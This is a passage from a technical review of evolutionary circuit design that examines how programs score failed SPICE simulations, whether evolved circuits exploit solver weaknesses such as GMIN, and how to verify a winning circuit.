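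The SPECS experiments also don't show how much the wiring rules contribute. Over four tasks with five runs each, SPECS found a successful circuit in 17 of 20 runs, compared with 3 of 20 for *SPICEMixer* on the same simulation budget. Gençer and colleagues attribute this to starting from very small circuits, the wiring rules, and dividing the population into groups of similar circuits. Of these, they tested only the grouping, by effectively switching it off, which made the results worse on average.

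### Wasted simulations and stepping stones

The main reason to prevent faults is to save computing time. If half of all candidates cannot be simulated, a program that never generates them can try twice as many usable circuits in the same computing time. If only 5% cannot be simulated, it can try about 5% more. In Koza's runs, failures became much rarer after a few generations, so prevention would have saved the most time early on. Programs whose edits keep breaking good circuits, such as those that use line-by-line crossover, should benefit for longer.

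A sound netlist is also easier to interpret. If a rule guarantees a DC path at every node, the winning circuit cannot depend on how the simulator or a repair treated a floating node. The circuit can still be numerically fragile for other reasons.

The main objection is that a faulty circuit may lead to a good one. Trefzer argues that an evolutionary program should be able to simulate even invalid circuits, because otherwise one faulty part rules out a whole circuit that is partly good. For example, an edit might add a transistor with an unconnected gate, and a later edit might connect the gate and complete an amplifier. If a rule forbids the intermediate circuit, the program has to make both changes at once.

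How much a rule hinders the search in this way depends on the available edits. SPECS can insert a component into an existing connection in a single step, so it doesn't need an intermediate circuit with a loose end. SAFE_CUT has no such alternative and leaves the component in place, so a program that relies on it may need more steps to reach the same circuit.

The objection also depends on the faulty circuit getting a reasonable score. If SPICE returns no result and the program assigns a very poor score, the circuit will rarely become a parent, so the search loses little if the encoding prevents it. A faulty circuit is worth keeping only if the simulator tolerates the fault, as with a loose resistor, or a repair makes it harmless.

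The Heidelberg comparison is useful here because the chip returned a voltage for every circuit, faulty or not, so neither algorithm lost evaluations to failed simulations. The ordinary algorithm could use circuits with floating nodes as intermediate steps, while Turtle excluded most of them. If such steps were important for these tasks, the ordinary algorithm should have scored clearly better in its 30 runs per task, and it did not. However, the two algorithms also mutated and combined circuits differently, so better edits in Turtle could have hidden harm from excluding these circuits.

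## How were failed simulations scored, and what did each rule reward?

Whether evolution can build on a faulty circuit depends on the score the circuit gets when SPICE returns no voltages. In their lowpass filter runs, Koza and colleagues gave every such circuit a score of 10⁸. Lower scores were better, and the successful filter from generation 32 scored 0.00781. A circuit that SPICE could not simulate therefore tied for last in its generation with all the others that had failed.

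The penalty is very large, but any score above 960 would probably have produced the same ranking. The test has 61 frequencies in the passband, where the target is 1 volt, and 35 in the stopband, where it is 0. The five in between do not count. The source supplies 2 volts. If the source and load resistors are equal, a plain wire delivers 1 volt to the load, and no candidate could exceed that because inductors and capacitors add no power. The worst working circuit would therefore output 0 volts in the passband and 1 volt in the stopband. Large errors count tenfold, so it would score 10 × (61 + 35) = 960.

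### How quickly selection removes the failures

Koza and colleagues give no exact failure rates, but a simple calculation shows how failures could fall from a large majority of the first generation to a minority within a few generations. Suppose 95% of the first generation fails, and the program picks each parent by drawing seven circuits at random and keeping the best. A failed circuit becomes a parent only if all seven have failed, which has a probability of 0.95⁷, or about 70%. SPICE can simulate the other 30% of parents. If children inherit their parents' status, 70% of the next generation fails, and a second round of selection raises the share of parents that SPICE can simulate to 1 − 0.70⁷, or about 92%.

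This illustration ignores new failures, but Koza and colleagues say that crossover and mutation continued to produce many. If one in five children of working circuits fails, the share of working circuits rises from 5% to 24%, 68% and 80% over three generations, then stays there. The penalty keeps failed circuits from reproducing, but it does not stop crossover and mutation from breaking working ones.

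The population also has to be large enough to contain some working circuits. Even if 99.9% of the first generation failed, a population of 640,000 would include about 640 that worked, and in this model they would supply most of the parents by the fourth round. A population of 400 would have a 67% chance of containing no working circuits. In that case, all its members would score the same, and selection would be random until an edit produced a working circuit.

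### Counting a missing output as 0 volts

A milder rule could treat a failed simulation as an output of 0 volts. A program can do this by accident if it fills its list of results with zeros before calling the simulator. Koza and colleagues did not do this. Under their scoring formula for the lowpass filter, a crashed circuit treated this way would pass at 40 of the 101 points (all 35 in the stopband and the five uncounted ones). It would be wrong by 1 volt at each of the 61 passband points, for a score of 610.

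That is better than some working circuits get, such as a highpass filter, which can score as badly as 960. But a plain wire scores 350, so evolution could still improve on a crash easily. On two of their other problems, the same rule would do more harm:

| Target | Points a crashed circuit would pass | Its score | Score of a constant 1 volt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowpass filter | 40 of 101 | 610 | 350 |
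| Highpass filter | 66 of 101 | 350 | 610 |
| Frequency discriminator | 95 of 101 | 900 | 1,250 |

The frequency discriminator has to output half a volt near 256 hertz, 1 volt near 2,560 hertz and nothing elsewhere, so a circuit with no output is correct at 94% of the test points. On the highpass filter, a crashed circuit would outrank the plain wire that the embryonic circuit contains before growth starts. Most of the first generation would then tie at 350, and working circuits that scored worse would die out.

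No circuit that crashed the simulator could have ended up as the best in any of these runs, since a score of 350 is still far worse than the successful highpass filter's 0.213. But failed circuits could fill the population early on, before working ones had time to improve.

### Scoring only the points that converged

A DC sweep or transient simulation can stop after only some points have succeeded. If a program sums or averages the errors at just those points, a circuit scores better when the simulation fails where the circuit would have done badly.

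The squaring task of Gençer and colleagues shows how much a circuit could gain from a failed simulation if missing test points added no error. A perfect circuit scores 1 over the 21 test points, and one whose output stays at 0 volts scores −3.76. Suppose the simulation of the 0-volt circuit gave results only at the five middle points, where the input is within 50 millivolts of zero. The targets there are at most 2.5 millivolts, so 0 volts is within the tolerance at all five. With no error added for the other 16 points, the circuit's fitness would be 0.994, higher than the 0.991 scored by the best squaring circuit from SPECS's five runs of a million simulations.

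On the square-root task, an ordinary crash would be enough to get a perfect fitness of 1. The input rises from 0 to 500 millivolts during a transient simulation, and both the input and the target start at 0 volts. If a circuit with no output crashed the simulation immediately after the first point, its total error would be zero. Evolution could easily maintain this result, because many different faults can stop a simulation.

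SPECS and the other works discussed here do not describe partial scoring. A program can score an incomplete simulation by counting each missing point as a large error. Koza and colleagues used a similar rule for a robot controller, although the failures there were the robot's, not SPICE's. The circuit had to steer a robot to 72 target points, and the score was the total travel time. Each target the robot did not reach within 80 time steps added 0.160 hours to the total, twice the longest possible time. The best controller's total was 1.541 hours, an average of 0.021 per target, so missing one target would have worsened its score by about 9%. Under this rule, a controller that misses one target still scores better than one that never moves.

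In *SPICEMixer*, the task was to evolve a latch, and the search scored each candidate with a 16-nanosecond transient simulation. Uhlich and colleagues then retested the best circuit from each run with a 1.6-millisecond simulation. One circuit had scored 0.9999 in the short test but produced incomplete SPICE data in the long one, and the results list it as "N/A".

That is a reasonable way to report a final check, but a search has to turn the missing result into a number. A flat penalty would have ranked this latch last, while averaging over only the tests that succeeded would have left its score at 0.9999. *SPICEMixer* does not say whether the circuit or the solver was at fault, so it is unclear which rule would have been fairer.

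### Time-outs and invalid numbers

A simulation that does not converge can also run for a very long time, so Uhlich and colleagues recommend a time-out in their paper on GraCo. Koza's population of 640,000 on 64 processors gave each processor 10,000 circuits per generation. If 95% of them failed and each failure took 10 seconds, the first generation would take more than 26 hours. With a limit of a tenth of a second, those failures would take about 16 minutes.

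A time-out makes the score depend on the computer. A circuit that takes nine seconds to simulate on an idle machine passes a ten-second limit there but may fail on a busy one, so repeating a run with the same random numbers can produce a different result. A limit on iterations avoids this problem. Both kinds of limit favour circuits that the solver handles quickly, which tend to be small and to lack positive feedback.

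Sometimes a simulation finishes without returning a usable number. This could happen in SPECS's first generation, where each circuit is a single component with its pins on randomly chosen input, output, supply and ground nets. If an n-type (NPN) transistor's base lands on the +15-volt supply and its emitter on the −15-volt supply, the exponential formula with SPICE's default transistor constants gives a current of about 10⁴⁸⁸ amperes. The largest double-precision number is about 10³⁰⁸, so the computer stores infinity. If a later step subtracts one infinity from another, the result is NaN ("not a number"). If all five nets are equally likely, about 7% of the transistors in the first generation would have 30 volts across a forward-biased junction.

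SPICE's limits on junction voltages may prevent such a calculation, in which case the simulation may fail. But if a NaN reaches the scoring code, its effect depends on how the programmer wrote the comparison. Any test of whether NaN is greater or less than another number is false, so Python's max function, given a list containing NaN and 1, returns whichever comes first. A circuit with an invalid score could therefore be ranked best in its generation because of its position in a list.

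GraCo, *SPICEMixer* and SPECS do not document how they handle invalid numbers. A scoring program should check that every output is finite before computing the score, and treat the simulation as failed if one is not. If it reads results from a file, it should also delete the old file before each simulation. Otherwise a crashed candidate can receive the previous candidate's score.

### Half a point for a disconnected output

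In *Transistor-Level Evolution of Digital Circuits Using a Special Circuit Simulator*, Žaloudek and Sekanina describe a graded rule from 2008. They evolved logic gates using their own simulator, which was about 209 times faster than SPICE on one task. The simulator starts from the power supply and ground and follows each signal through the transistors that conduct. It has no convergence problems because it doesn't solve equations for voltages. Every output is a strong or weak 1, a strong or weak 0, disconnected, or undefined. An undefined output means that a 1 and a 0 met somewhere in the circuit, which is a short.

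The program tests every combination of inputs and adds up the points:

| Output | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct value | 1 |
| Correct value, but weak | 0.75 |
| Disconnected | 0.5 |
| Wrong value | 0 |
| Undefined (short) | −0.5 |

A NAND gate has four input combinations and should output 1, 1, 1 and 0. An output that is always disconnected scores 0.5 for each combination, or 2 in total. That is higher than the score for a constant 0, which is correct for one combination and scores 1. On a physical chip or in SPICE, a disconnected output would still have some voltage, set by leakage or GMIN, and could read as either value.

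The half point makes more sense for a gate that is only partly built. A standard NAND gate has two transistors that connect the output to the supply when an input is 0, and two more in series that connect it to ground when both inputs are 1. By these rules, its score would develop as follows:

| Circuit | Output for inputs 00, 01, 10, 11 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Output always disconnected | none, none, none, none | 2 |
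| One transistor to the supply | 1, 1, none, none | 3 |
| Both transistors to the supply | 1, 1, 1, none | 3.5 |
| The same, plus one transistor directly to ground | 1, 1, short, 0 | 2.5 |
| Complete gate | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 4 |

Each correct addition raises the score, and the circuit that causes a short loses a point. The gate with both supply transistors also scores higher than a constant 1, which gets 3, because a missing answer is easier to correct than a wrong one. Correcting a constant 1 would require breaking the path to the supply as well as adding one to ground.

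A disconnected output can't get the maximum score, which requires a strong, correct value for every input combination. The rule therefore affects how evolution searches more than the final result, unless a run ends early. The wiring rules also prevent the constant 0 in this comparison. Only n-type transistors may connect to ground, and only inputs may control them, so none conducts when all inputs are 0.

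The same scoring can also stall the search. A four-input NOR gate should output 1 when all inputs are 0 and output 0 for the other 15 combinations. Žaloudek and Sekanina report that evolution easily found the 15 zeros and then stopped, because any change would spoil some of them. Under their point values, four transistors to ground score 15.5 out of 16, because they produce the 15 zeros but leave the output disconnected when all inputs are 0. The circuit still needs a chain of four transistors to the supply. A chain of only three gives the correct 1 but causes a short for one other combination, which lowers the score to 14.5.

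Žaloudek and Sekanina solved this by adding a fake fifth input, which let them give the difficult combination more weight by testing it more often. All 90 runs then succeeded. Perfect scores were less reliable for more complex circuits, many of which later failed in SPICE.

SPICE, by contrast, can usually find a solution for the shorted NAND gate, because the two conducting transistors between the supply and ground have some resistance. The solution has a steady current and an output between 0 and 1. A score based on output voltages would penalise the wrong output but not the current. Žaloudek and Sekanina's rule penalises a short anywhere in the circuit, even if the output would have been correct.

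### Penalising circuits that SPICE can solve

Koza's group later extended the severe penalty to some circuits that SPICE may be able to solve. Koza, Jones and colleagues write in *Toward Automated Design of Industrial-Strength Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming* that none of their earlier runs removed candidates that lacked a connection to the input, the output or the power supplies, or that drew enormous currents. Their newer program removes both kinds, which they argue saves computing time and leaves more useful variety in the population.

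A program can check the connections before it runs SPICE, but it needs the simulation results to check the supply current. A limit on that current catches a problem that a penalty for failed simulations misses. For example, it would reject the earlier pair of unequal voltage sources, which carries 2,000 amperes, even if the output voltage were perfect. It would not catch a node whose voltage depends on GMIN, because the currents there are about a picoampere.

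The same chapter describes a scoring problem that arises even when the simulator works correctly. If an amplifier's score gives equal weight to gain, bias (an unwanted shift in the output voltage) and distortion, a bare wire scores very well because it has no bias or distortion. Almost any single change to the wire lowers the score, so the search can get stuck there. A harsh penalty for failed simulations probably makes it harder to escape, because a wire always simulates and many of the changes that could lead away from it produce circuits that don't.

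### What the recent papers leave out

GraCo, SPICEMixer and SPECS all depend on ngspice, but none states what score a failed simulation receives. Their scoring formulas and results allow some inferences.

In SPECS, the failure score cannot be a default such as 0, because many working circuits score far below that. A circuit with no output has a fitness of 0.06 on the cubing task, −3.76 on squaring and about −98 on cube root. A 1-ohm resistor from the +15-volt supply to the output scores about −3,140 on squaring. If failures scored 0, they would rank above all of these results except the 0.06 on cubing.

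The published results suggest that Gençer and colleagues avoided this mistake. On the square-root task, 50 runs of three million simulations each had an average best fitness of 0.73, with a standard deviation of 1.22. Fitness cannot exceed 1, so a spread this large means that at least one run ended below 0. If failures had scored 0, a single failed simulation would have raised that run's best fitness to 0. The program therefore almost certainly scored failures below 0 or left them out.

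SPECS chooses parents by rank, so how much lower failed circuits scored would matter little for most candidates. But it also divides the population into groups, which could give failed circuits some protection. If every member of a group failed, the program would still keep one of them and let the group reproduce until its best fitness had gone more than ten generations without improving. With four active groups, the lowest-ranked gets a tenth of the offspring, or about 40 circuits per generation. A faulty design would therefore have several hundred chances to produce a working one, though the paper does not report whether every member of a group ever failed.

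*SPICEMixer* chooses parents by rank from the 30 best circuits found so far. Once the search has 30 working circuits, a failed circuit that scores lower than all of them can't become a parent. SPICEMixer scores circuits with GraCo's reward, which ranges from −1 to 1 and averages several measurements, such as voltages, delays and power. If an output never switches, it has no rise time to measure. A program that averaged only the available measurements could give that circuit the maximum score of 1 for its steady voltages and then stop the search. GraCo's formula divides by the full number of measurements, but Uhlich and colleagues do not say what value a missing one gets.

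A very large penalty would be harmful in GraCo because rewards are used to train a neural network that generates circuits, not only to rank them. One of its training methods takes each circuit's reward, subtracts the average of the other circuits in the batch and divides by a measure of their spread. If one circuit in a batch of 256 failed and received −10⁸, the spread would be about 10⁸, and the training signals for two working circuits with rewards of 0 and 1 would differ by only about 10⁻⁸. The network would learn to avoid that failure but almost nothing about which of the other circuits was better. Limiting rewards to the range from −1 to 1 prevents this.

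GraCo can discard faulty circuits before simulation, so they don't need a score. For random circuits, the floating-net check alone raised the average reward to −0.02, a larger gain than from all four checks together. One possible reason is that the program made at most ten attempts per circuit, and it runs out of attempts more often when the test is stricter. Ten failures in a row happen about once in a thousand cases if random circuits fail the test half the time, but in 60% of cases if they fail 95% of the time.

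### What a flat penalty costs

Koza's rule ensures that no circuit can gain by crashing. Its main drawback is that it discards all information about why a simulation failed. An amplifier that lacks only a resistor to set one gate voltage gets the same score, 10⁸, as a tangle of parts with two conflicting voltage sources. Selection therefore treats them as equal, even though a single edit could repair the amplifier.

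A program could rank failed circuits by their number of structural faults, as long as all of them stayed below the working ones. In the earlier illustration, this would affect the 70% of first-round parents that come from draws of seven failed circuits, but only 8% in the second round and almost none in the third. The benefit would therefore be brief for a population as large as Koza's. It would matter more for a small population that starts with no working circuits. The ranking would also favour very small circuits, which have fewer places for a fault.

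The flat penalty also rejects sound circuits when the solver fails on them, and it rejects far more of them in sweeps with many points. Koza and colleagues tested the robot controller with a nested DC sweep of 41 values for each of two inputs, or 1,681 points. Suppose SPICE has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing at each point of a sound circuit, and one failure ends the sweep. About 81% of sound controllers would then get the penalty, compared with 2% of sound circuits in a 21-point sweep. Real failures tend to cluster, because each point starts from the previous solution, so the true difference is probably smaller.

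A netlist that fails once normally fails every time with the same settings, so it gets the penalty in every generation and the rejections do not average out over a run. Latches and other circuits with positive feedback are the most likely to fail this way, because the solver often needs a hint about their starting state. A search for such circuits may drift towards designs that converge easily, even if others would work better.

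A program can reduce this loss by simulating failed candidates again with a different initial guess or a slower, more robust method. If 5% of candidates fail and a second attempt takes ten times as long as a normal simulation, total computing time rises by about half. The second attempt should keep the original tolerances, because looser ones could give a failed circuit a better score than it would have earned under the normal settings.

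## Did evolved circuits exploit the simulator's numerical weaknesses, and how was that checked?

None of the works discussed here shows that an evolved circuit owed its score to numerical error in SPICE. To show this, someone would have to change only a solver setting, such as GMIN or the time step, find that the score collapses, and confirm that the lower score is the correct one. Without that last check, the new setting might be the one that introduced the error.

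Circuits that do well in one evaluation but fail in another, such as a second simulator or a chip, are weaker evidence that evolution exploited the solver. The two evaluations usually differ in their transistor characteristics, and when they do, one can infer little about the solver from the failure. Examples derived only from how SPICE works are weaker evidence still. GMIN alone can hold a node at 1 volt, for instance, and a repair resistor can turn two capacitors into a highpass filter. These examples show that evolution could have exploited a numerical loophole, but not that it did.

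Most of the published cases are disagreements, but they still show how often a search ends in a circuit that works only in the evaluation used to select it.

### Logic circuits that failed in SPICE

At Brno University of Technology, Žaloudek and Sekanina evolved logic circuits in their fast six-level simulator and then checked them in SPICE. Their simulator ran about 209 times faster than SPICE on a four-input NOR gate, a speed-up that would cut a day of SPICE simulation to about seven minutes. For the final check, they used a detailed transistor model and ran static and transient simulations at several speeds and with several loads.

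The simplest gates evolved into well-known designs. An XOR gate, which they tested more closely, still gave a clean output in SPICE with ten other gates attached and with input signals as short as 1.5 nanoseconds. The results were much worse for three larger circuits:

| Circuit | Transistor limit | Runs | Perfect score in the fast simulator | Also correct in SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAND/NOR gate | 10 | 100 | 100 | 33 |
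| Multiplexer | 15 | 100 | 100 | 49 |
| Multiplexer | 8 | 100 | 95 | 19 |
| Full adder | 30 | 20 | 17 | 4 |
| Full adder | 25 | 20 | 8 | 1 |
| Full adder | 23 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Full adder | 21 | 20 | 1 | 0 |

The NAND/NOR gate has a control input that switches it between the two functions. The multiplexer passes on one of two inputs, and the full adder adds three bits. Žaloudek and Sekanina report percentages of all runs, so the 20% for the largest adder means 4 of 20 runs, or 4 of the 17 circuits with a perfect score.

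Of the 67 failed NAND/NOR gates, 55 gave a wrong output for only one of the eight input combinations, 11 for two and one for four. SPICE's results matched the fast simulator's for about 90% of the individual outputs, but a logic gate with even one wrong output is faulty.

The zeros for the two smallest adders mean little, because only three circuits reached the SPICE test. If each had the same 4-in-17 chance of working as the largest adders, all three would fail about 45% of the time. The multiplexer results are firmer: with otherwise identical settings, 49% of the perfect scorers worked in SPICE when the limit was 15 transistors, but only 20% did when it was 8. Sound designs may be rarer at the smaller size, while designs that work only in the coarse model remain easy to find.

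Žaloudek and Sekanina attribute these failures to physical properties of transistors that their fast simulator leaves out. The circuits did not exploit SPICE's arithmetic, because SPICE played no part in selecting them, and the fast simulator has no tolerances, GMIN or time steps to exploit. In SPICE, the outputs resembled the intended signals but were badly degraded for some inputs.

It is unclear whether evolution favoured the unsound circuits. A run ended as soon as one circuit had a perfect score, so if most circuits with perfect scores are unsound, most runs would end with an unsound one even if selection did not favour them. Showing that selection favoured them would require measuring how common unsound circuits are among perfect scorers found without selection.

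The experiment shows that a circuit can get a perfect score and still be faulty. Two-thirds of the NAND/NOR gates were faulty, yet they had the same scores as the others. A search that uses SPICE should do better, because SPICE's numerical errors are normally far smaller than the difference between a six-level model and a real transistor.

### Koza's second simulation

Koza and colleagues simulated all their evolved circuits again in MicroSim, a commercial program. They had changed SPICE considerably so that it could run inside their genetic programming system. If one of those changes, or a mistake in the scoring code, had produced a false success, the second simulation would probably have exposed it.

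Their amplifier offers a further check. Evolution scored it on a DC sweep with a handful of input voltages, but the published results cover three analyses:

- The DC sweep gave an amplification of 60 decibels, or 1,000 times, and an unwanted output shift of 0.2 volts.
- A transient analysis at 1,000 hertz gave 59.7 decibels, a shift of 0.18 volts and 0.17% distortion.
- An AC analysis at 1,000 hertz gave 59.7 decibels.

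An amplification of 59.7 decibels is a factor of 966, so the results differ by about 3%, or possibly less if the 60 is rounded.

This agreement rules out one numerical fault and makes two others unlikely. False ringing can't explain the amplification, because it arises from time steps, which the DC and AC analyses don't use. An unstable operating point is unlikely. The AC analysis could report a high gain at such a point, but in the transient analysis the 1,000-hertz signal would push the circuit away from it. Poor convergence at one or two points of the DC sweep would not normally produce the same gain in the AC analysis, which computes it from the slopes of the transistor curves at a single operating point.

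The agreement among the three analyses does not rule out dependence on GMIN. If GMIN sets a voltage that controls one of the transistors, it does so in all three, and the amplification will be the same in each.

Using MicroSim does not solve this problem, because its simulator, PSpice, and the program that Koza and colleagues modified both descend from Berkeley SPICE. They use the same basic solution method, the same default GMIN and similar transistor equations, so a node that GMIN holds at 1 volt in one program would probably be at 1 volt in the other. The second simulation also would not reveal dependence on a repair resistor if the netlist still contained it.

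The concern is smaller for the filters, which contain only resistors, capacitors and inductors. They have no junctions for GMIN to bridge, and SPICE solves them without iteration. Agreement between the two programs therefore makes a numerical exploit unlikely, though a filter could still depend on a repair.

### Circuits that people built

Building a circuit is a stronger test, since a physical circuit has no GMIN or solver tolerances. A team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory built a six-transistor gate that it had evolved in SPICE. The gate switches between NAND and NOR when its supply voltage changes between 1.8 and 3.3 volts. Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues, in *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation*, describe it as the first custom chip with an evolved topology.

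Stoica and colleagues ran their search with 40 candidates, 400 generations and a simplified transistor model. When the program found a floating node, it connected a new component there, and that component became part of the evolved design. The simulation therefore included no hidden resistor that the finished chip lacked. They tested the chip with every possible sequence of inputs, and its behaviour agreed very well with the simulation.

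This shows that at least one circuit evolved in SPICE did not depend on the solver. It doesn't show how typical that is, because the team built only one design, and it had already passed tests with a detailed transistor model, a second manufacturing process, different temperatures and different supply voltages.

The same paper describes earlier circuits that failed such tests. An OR gate worked for the one sequence of inputs used during evolution but responded very slowly to others. An AND gate worked with a capacitor at its output but could not properly drive a copy of itself. Simulation did not reveal either problem because the score did not include the relevant test.

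A NAND gate from the same group is closer to a numerical problem. It gave correct outputs when its inputs changed within microseconds, but wrong ones when the simulation lasted seconds. Stoica and colleagues explain that such gates work only if the inputs switch before stored charge drains.

Storing charge is a real effect, and some memory chips rely on it. But in SPICE, the rate at which the charge drains can depend on GMIN. If a node has a capacitance of 1 picofarad and GMIN is its only path for current, its voltage falls to 37% in:

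10⁻¹² farads / 10⁻¹² siemens = 1 second

Reducing GMIN tenfold would extend this to 10 seconds. The simulated gate may therefore have failed after seconds partly because of a solver setting, although leakage in the transistor model may have mattered more. Stoica and colleagues treat the failure as a gap in the test, and lengthened the simulation to 1.5 seconds when they evolved the gate they later built. Repeating the NAND simulation with a smaller GMIN would show whether GMIN contributed to the failure.

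Rák, Gandhi and Cserey (2009) built another circuit evolved in SPICE, described in *Chua's Circuit Topology Evolution Using Genetic Algorithm*. Chua's circuit is a simple electronic circuit that behaves chaotically, and its unusual part is a resistor-like component whose current-voltage curve has three straight segments. The team evolved new versions of this component and found more than a dozen that worked in simulation. They assembled one on a breadboard, and an oscilloscope showed both the intended curve and the double spiral typical of the chaotic circuit.

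Chaos makes numerical checks harder because tiny rounding errors grow until two correct simulations produce different waveforms. Rák and colleagues avoided this by scoring only the current-voltage curve, at 1,000 to 2,000 points. They also replaced any resistor that mutation had reduced below 1 ohm with a plain connection, which kept very small resistances out of the equations.

Rák and colleagues' program specified resistances to six decimal places. When they cut off the decimals, the curve hardly changed. This rules out a good score that depends on an exact numerical coincidence. The test would not expose a voltage set by GMIN, because small changes in resistance might barely affect it.

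Oscillator results are more suspect because SPICE can create false oscillation or damp a real one. Aggarwal lists 14 oscillator designs found by a genetic algorithm. Seven were stable in SPICE and seven were unstable "with the implementation used". That wording suggests the instability came from how the circuits were built from transistors, not from the solver. Confirming this would require comparing simulations with different time steps and integration methods.

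### What evolution on chips adds

Circuits evolved on physical hardware have clearly exploited properties that nobody intended them to use. The best-known example is Adrian Thompson's circuit for distinguishing tones, which he evolved on a programmable logic chip. According to Trefzer, some parts of it had no connection to the rest but were still essential. Stoica and colleagues say that a circuit Thompson evolved this way worked differently on another chip of the same type, and even in another area of the same chip.

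Hackaday's *How To Evolve A Radio* (2018) describes an evolved "oscillator" that relies on a nearby source of electrical noise. It would look like a working oscillator from its output alone. This is the physical counterpart of false ringing in a simulation, although the circuit's signal is real.

These examples show that selection favors circuits that score well, whether or not they do so in the intended way, but they are not evidence that evolution can find and improve circuits that score well by exploiting SPICE's arithmetic.

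A simulator is also more vulnerable than hardware because its errors normally repeat. On the Heidelberg chip, Trefzer found transistor gates connected only to each other, whose voltage depended on charge left over from the previous circuit. These circuits probably behaved unstably, and he expects that selection removed most of them for that reason. SPICE normally gives the same result each time it simulates the same netlist with the same settings, so a floating gate with a favourable but false voltage would keep that voltage in every generation.

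Trefzer also transferred circuits from the chip to SPICE, with 50 evolution runs for each task and resistors in place of the chip's closed switches. About 50 to 70% of the logic gates failed in SPICE. About half of the comparators failed in the DC simulation and three-quarters in the transient one. (The separate paper on the Turtle algorithm reported that about 30% of its logic gates did not work at all.)

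On two other chips, the logic gates worked equally well and the comparators had only about 0.15 to 0.25 volts more error, so the circuits had not simply adapted to one particular chip. A more likely explanation is that the netlists left out relevant parts of the chip. One evolved circuit behaved like a comparator on the chip and in a simulation that included the switch resistances, but like an inverter when Trefzer simulated the transistors alone. Both simulations used the same solver, so the difference came from the netlist.

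A more direct test is to run the same search on the chip and in SPICE. Trefzer did this for comparators, with 30 runs in each. The final scores and the numbers of transistors covered the same ranges. If SPICE's numerical weaknesses had made high scores easier to reach, the SPICE runs should have ended with better scores than the chip runs, which had no such weaknesses to exploit.

This is reasonable evidence against a large and common loophole on that task, but 30 runs are too few to rule out a rare one. Even if none of the 30 final circuits used a loophole, the true rate could be as high as about 10%. A larger comparison would have taken a long time, because each run took about 23 hours in SPICE and a little over three on the chip.

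The runs in SPICE also improved in sudden jumps, while those on the chip improved more smoothly. Trefzer attributes this difference to the many small physical effects on the chip, which let a circuit's output change in finer steps. A jump in fitness is therefore not by itself a sign that a search in SPICE has found a loophole.

Stoica and colleagues describe "mixtrinsic" evolution, in which the program tests some candidates in the simulator and others on a programmable chip, switching between the two over the generations. A design that works only in simulation will eventually score poorly on the chip and disappear. This version needs suitable hardware, but the group later used the method with several software models instead.

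### Why the lack of a demonstrated exploit says little

Few published checks could have found a numerical exploit. The MicroSim comparison used a related program with similar defaults, and the chip comparisons changed the transistor behaviour along with the solver. Koza, Stoica, Rák and their colleagues do not report repeating a simulation with a different GMIN or tighter tolerances. The works discussed here are only a sample of three decades of research, and a researcher who finds that a winning circuit is false may discard it and start another run without reporting it.

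The iris-flower classifiers in *SPICEMixer* are the best candidates for a closer look because they contain transistors with unconnected gates. If rerunning the simulations with a different GMIN or a different starting guess for those gates changed the classifications, that would be strong evidence of a numerical exploit, but if the classifications stayed the same, the floating gates would probably be harmless leftovers. These simulations would take far less computing time than the search that produced the circuits.

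### How to check an evolved circuit

A thorough check of one winning circuit takes perhaps a hundred simulations, which is negligible after a run of several million. The check should start from the exact netlist that SPICE scored, including any repairs, and first reproduce the original score with the original settings. If the score does not reproduce, the scoring program may be at fault, for example because it read an old results file.

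The next steps should change one thing at a time and compare the voltages as well as the score. The acceptable change depends on the accuracy claimed for the circuit. A shift of 1 millivolt would not matter in most logic gates, but it is 50 times the mean error of the best cubing circuit that Gençer and colleagues evolved.

1. Tighten the tolerances tenfold. This exposes answers that passed the stopping test too early. In the earlier example of slow convergence, the solver stopped almost 25 millivolts from the solution. With tolerances ten times tighter, it would stop about 2.5 millivolts away, so the output would visibly move. Getting there takes about 230 more iterations, so the user also has to raise ngspice's default limit of 100. A circuit that no longer converges needs further investigation but is not necessarily false.

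2. Raise GMIN tenfold, then lower it in several tenfold steps. This exposes voltages that depend on the added conductance. A single step may not be enough, and the earlier pair of identical diodes would not respond at all. To find such nodes, add a current source of 1 picoampere to each internal node in turn. At a node with only two GMIN conductances, the voltage would move by about half a volt, but at a node with a 1-megohm resistor to ground, it would move by a microvolt. A large shift can also occur at a real node with very little leakage, but such a node would be unreliable in a physical circuit anyway.

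3. For transient simulations, halve the largest permitted time step and repeat the test with both the trapezoidal and the Gear method. This exposes false ringing and oscillations that numerical damping has hidden. If the two methods disagree, keep shortening the steps until their results come together. The simulation should also run for much longer than it did during evolution, which would reveal circuits like the NAND gate that relied on stored charge.

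4. Change the starting guess. Twenty sets of random node voltages within the supply range, entered with .NODESET, will often reveal whether the circuit has more than one operating point. Running a DC sweep both upwards and downwards tests for the same fault. A transient simulation with a small disturbance shows whether the operating point is stable.

5. Remove every component that the repair procedure added. If the circuit then becomes unsolvable, change the value of the added resistor and connect it to a different voltage instead of ground. This exposes designs that depend on the repair.

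6. Simulate the circuit in a program with an unrelated solver. This can expose programming errors and stopping rules that all SPICE versions share. Trefzer notes that most circuit simulators are based on SPICE, so a different brand name is not enough. Spectre is a better choice than another SPICE version because it also checks that the currents at each node add up to zero. The transistor equations and their parameters should be the same in both programs, since otherwise a disagreement may come from the models. A cheaper alternative is a short program that takes the voltages from SPICE, calculates the current through each component without GMIN, and adds up the currents at every node. A sum that is large compared with the individual currents indicates either poor convergence or dependence on GMIN.

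7. Build the circuit, preferably several copies. This tests everything at once, including effects that no simulation contained, such as stray capacitance and differences between components of the same type. It also makes the cause of a failure harder to identify, so it should come last. If a circuit passes the first six steps and fails when built, the component models or the construction are more likely to be at fault than the solver. Several copies guard against the opposite mistake, a circuit that works only because of a peculiarity of one chip, as Thompson's did.

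Some of these checks need little enough computation to run during evolution. In a population of 400, simulating the best ten candidates again with a different GMIN adds 2.5% to the number of simulations. If the program keeps the worse of the two scores, a design that needs one particular GMIN can't stay at the top. Evolution may still find a false design that scores well at both values, like the pair of identical diodes, so at least one check should be saved until the search is over.
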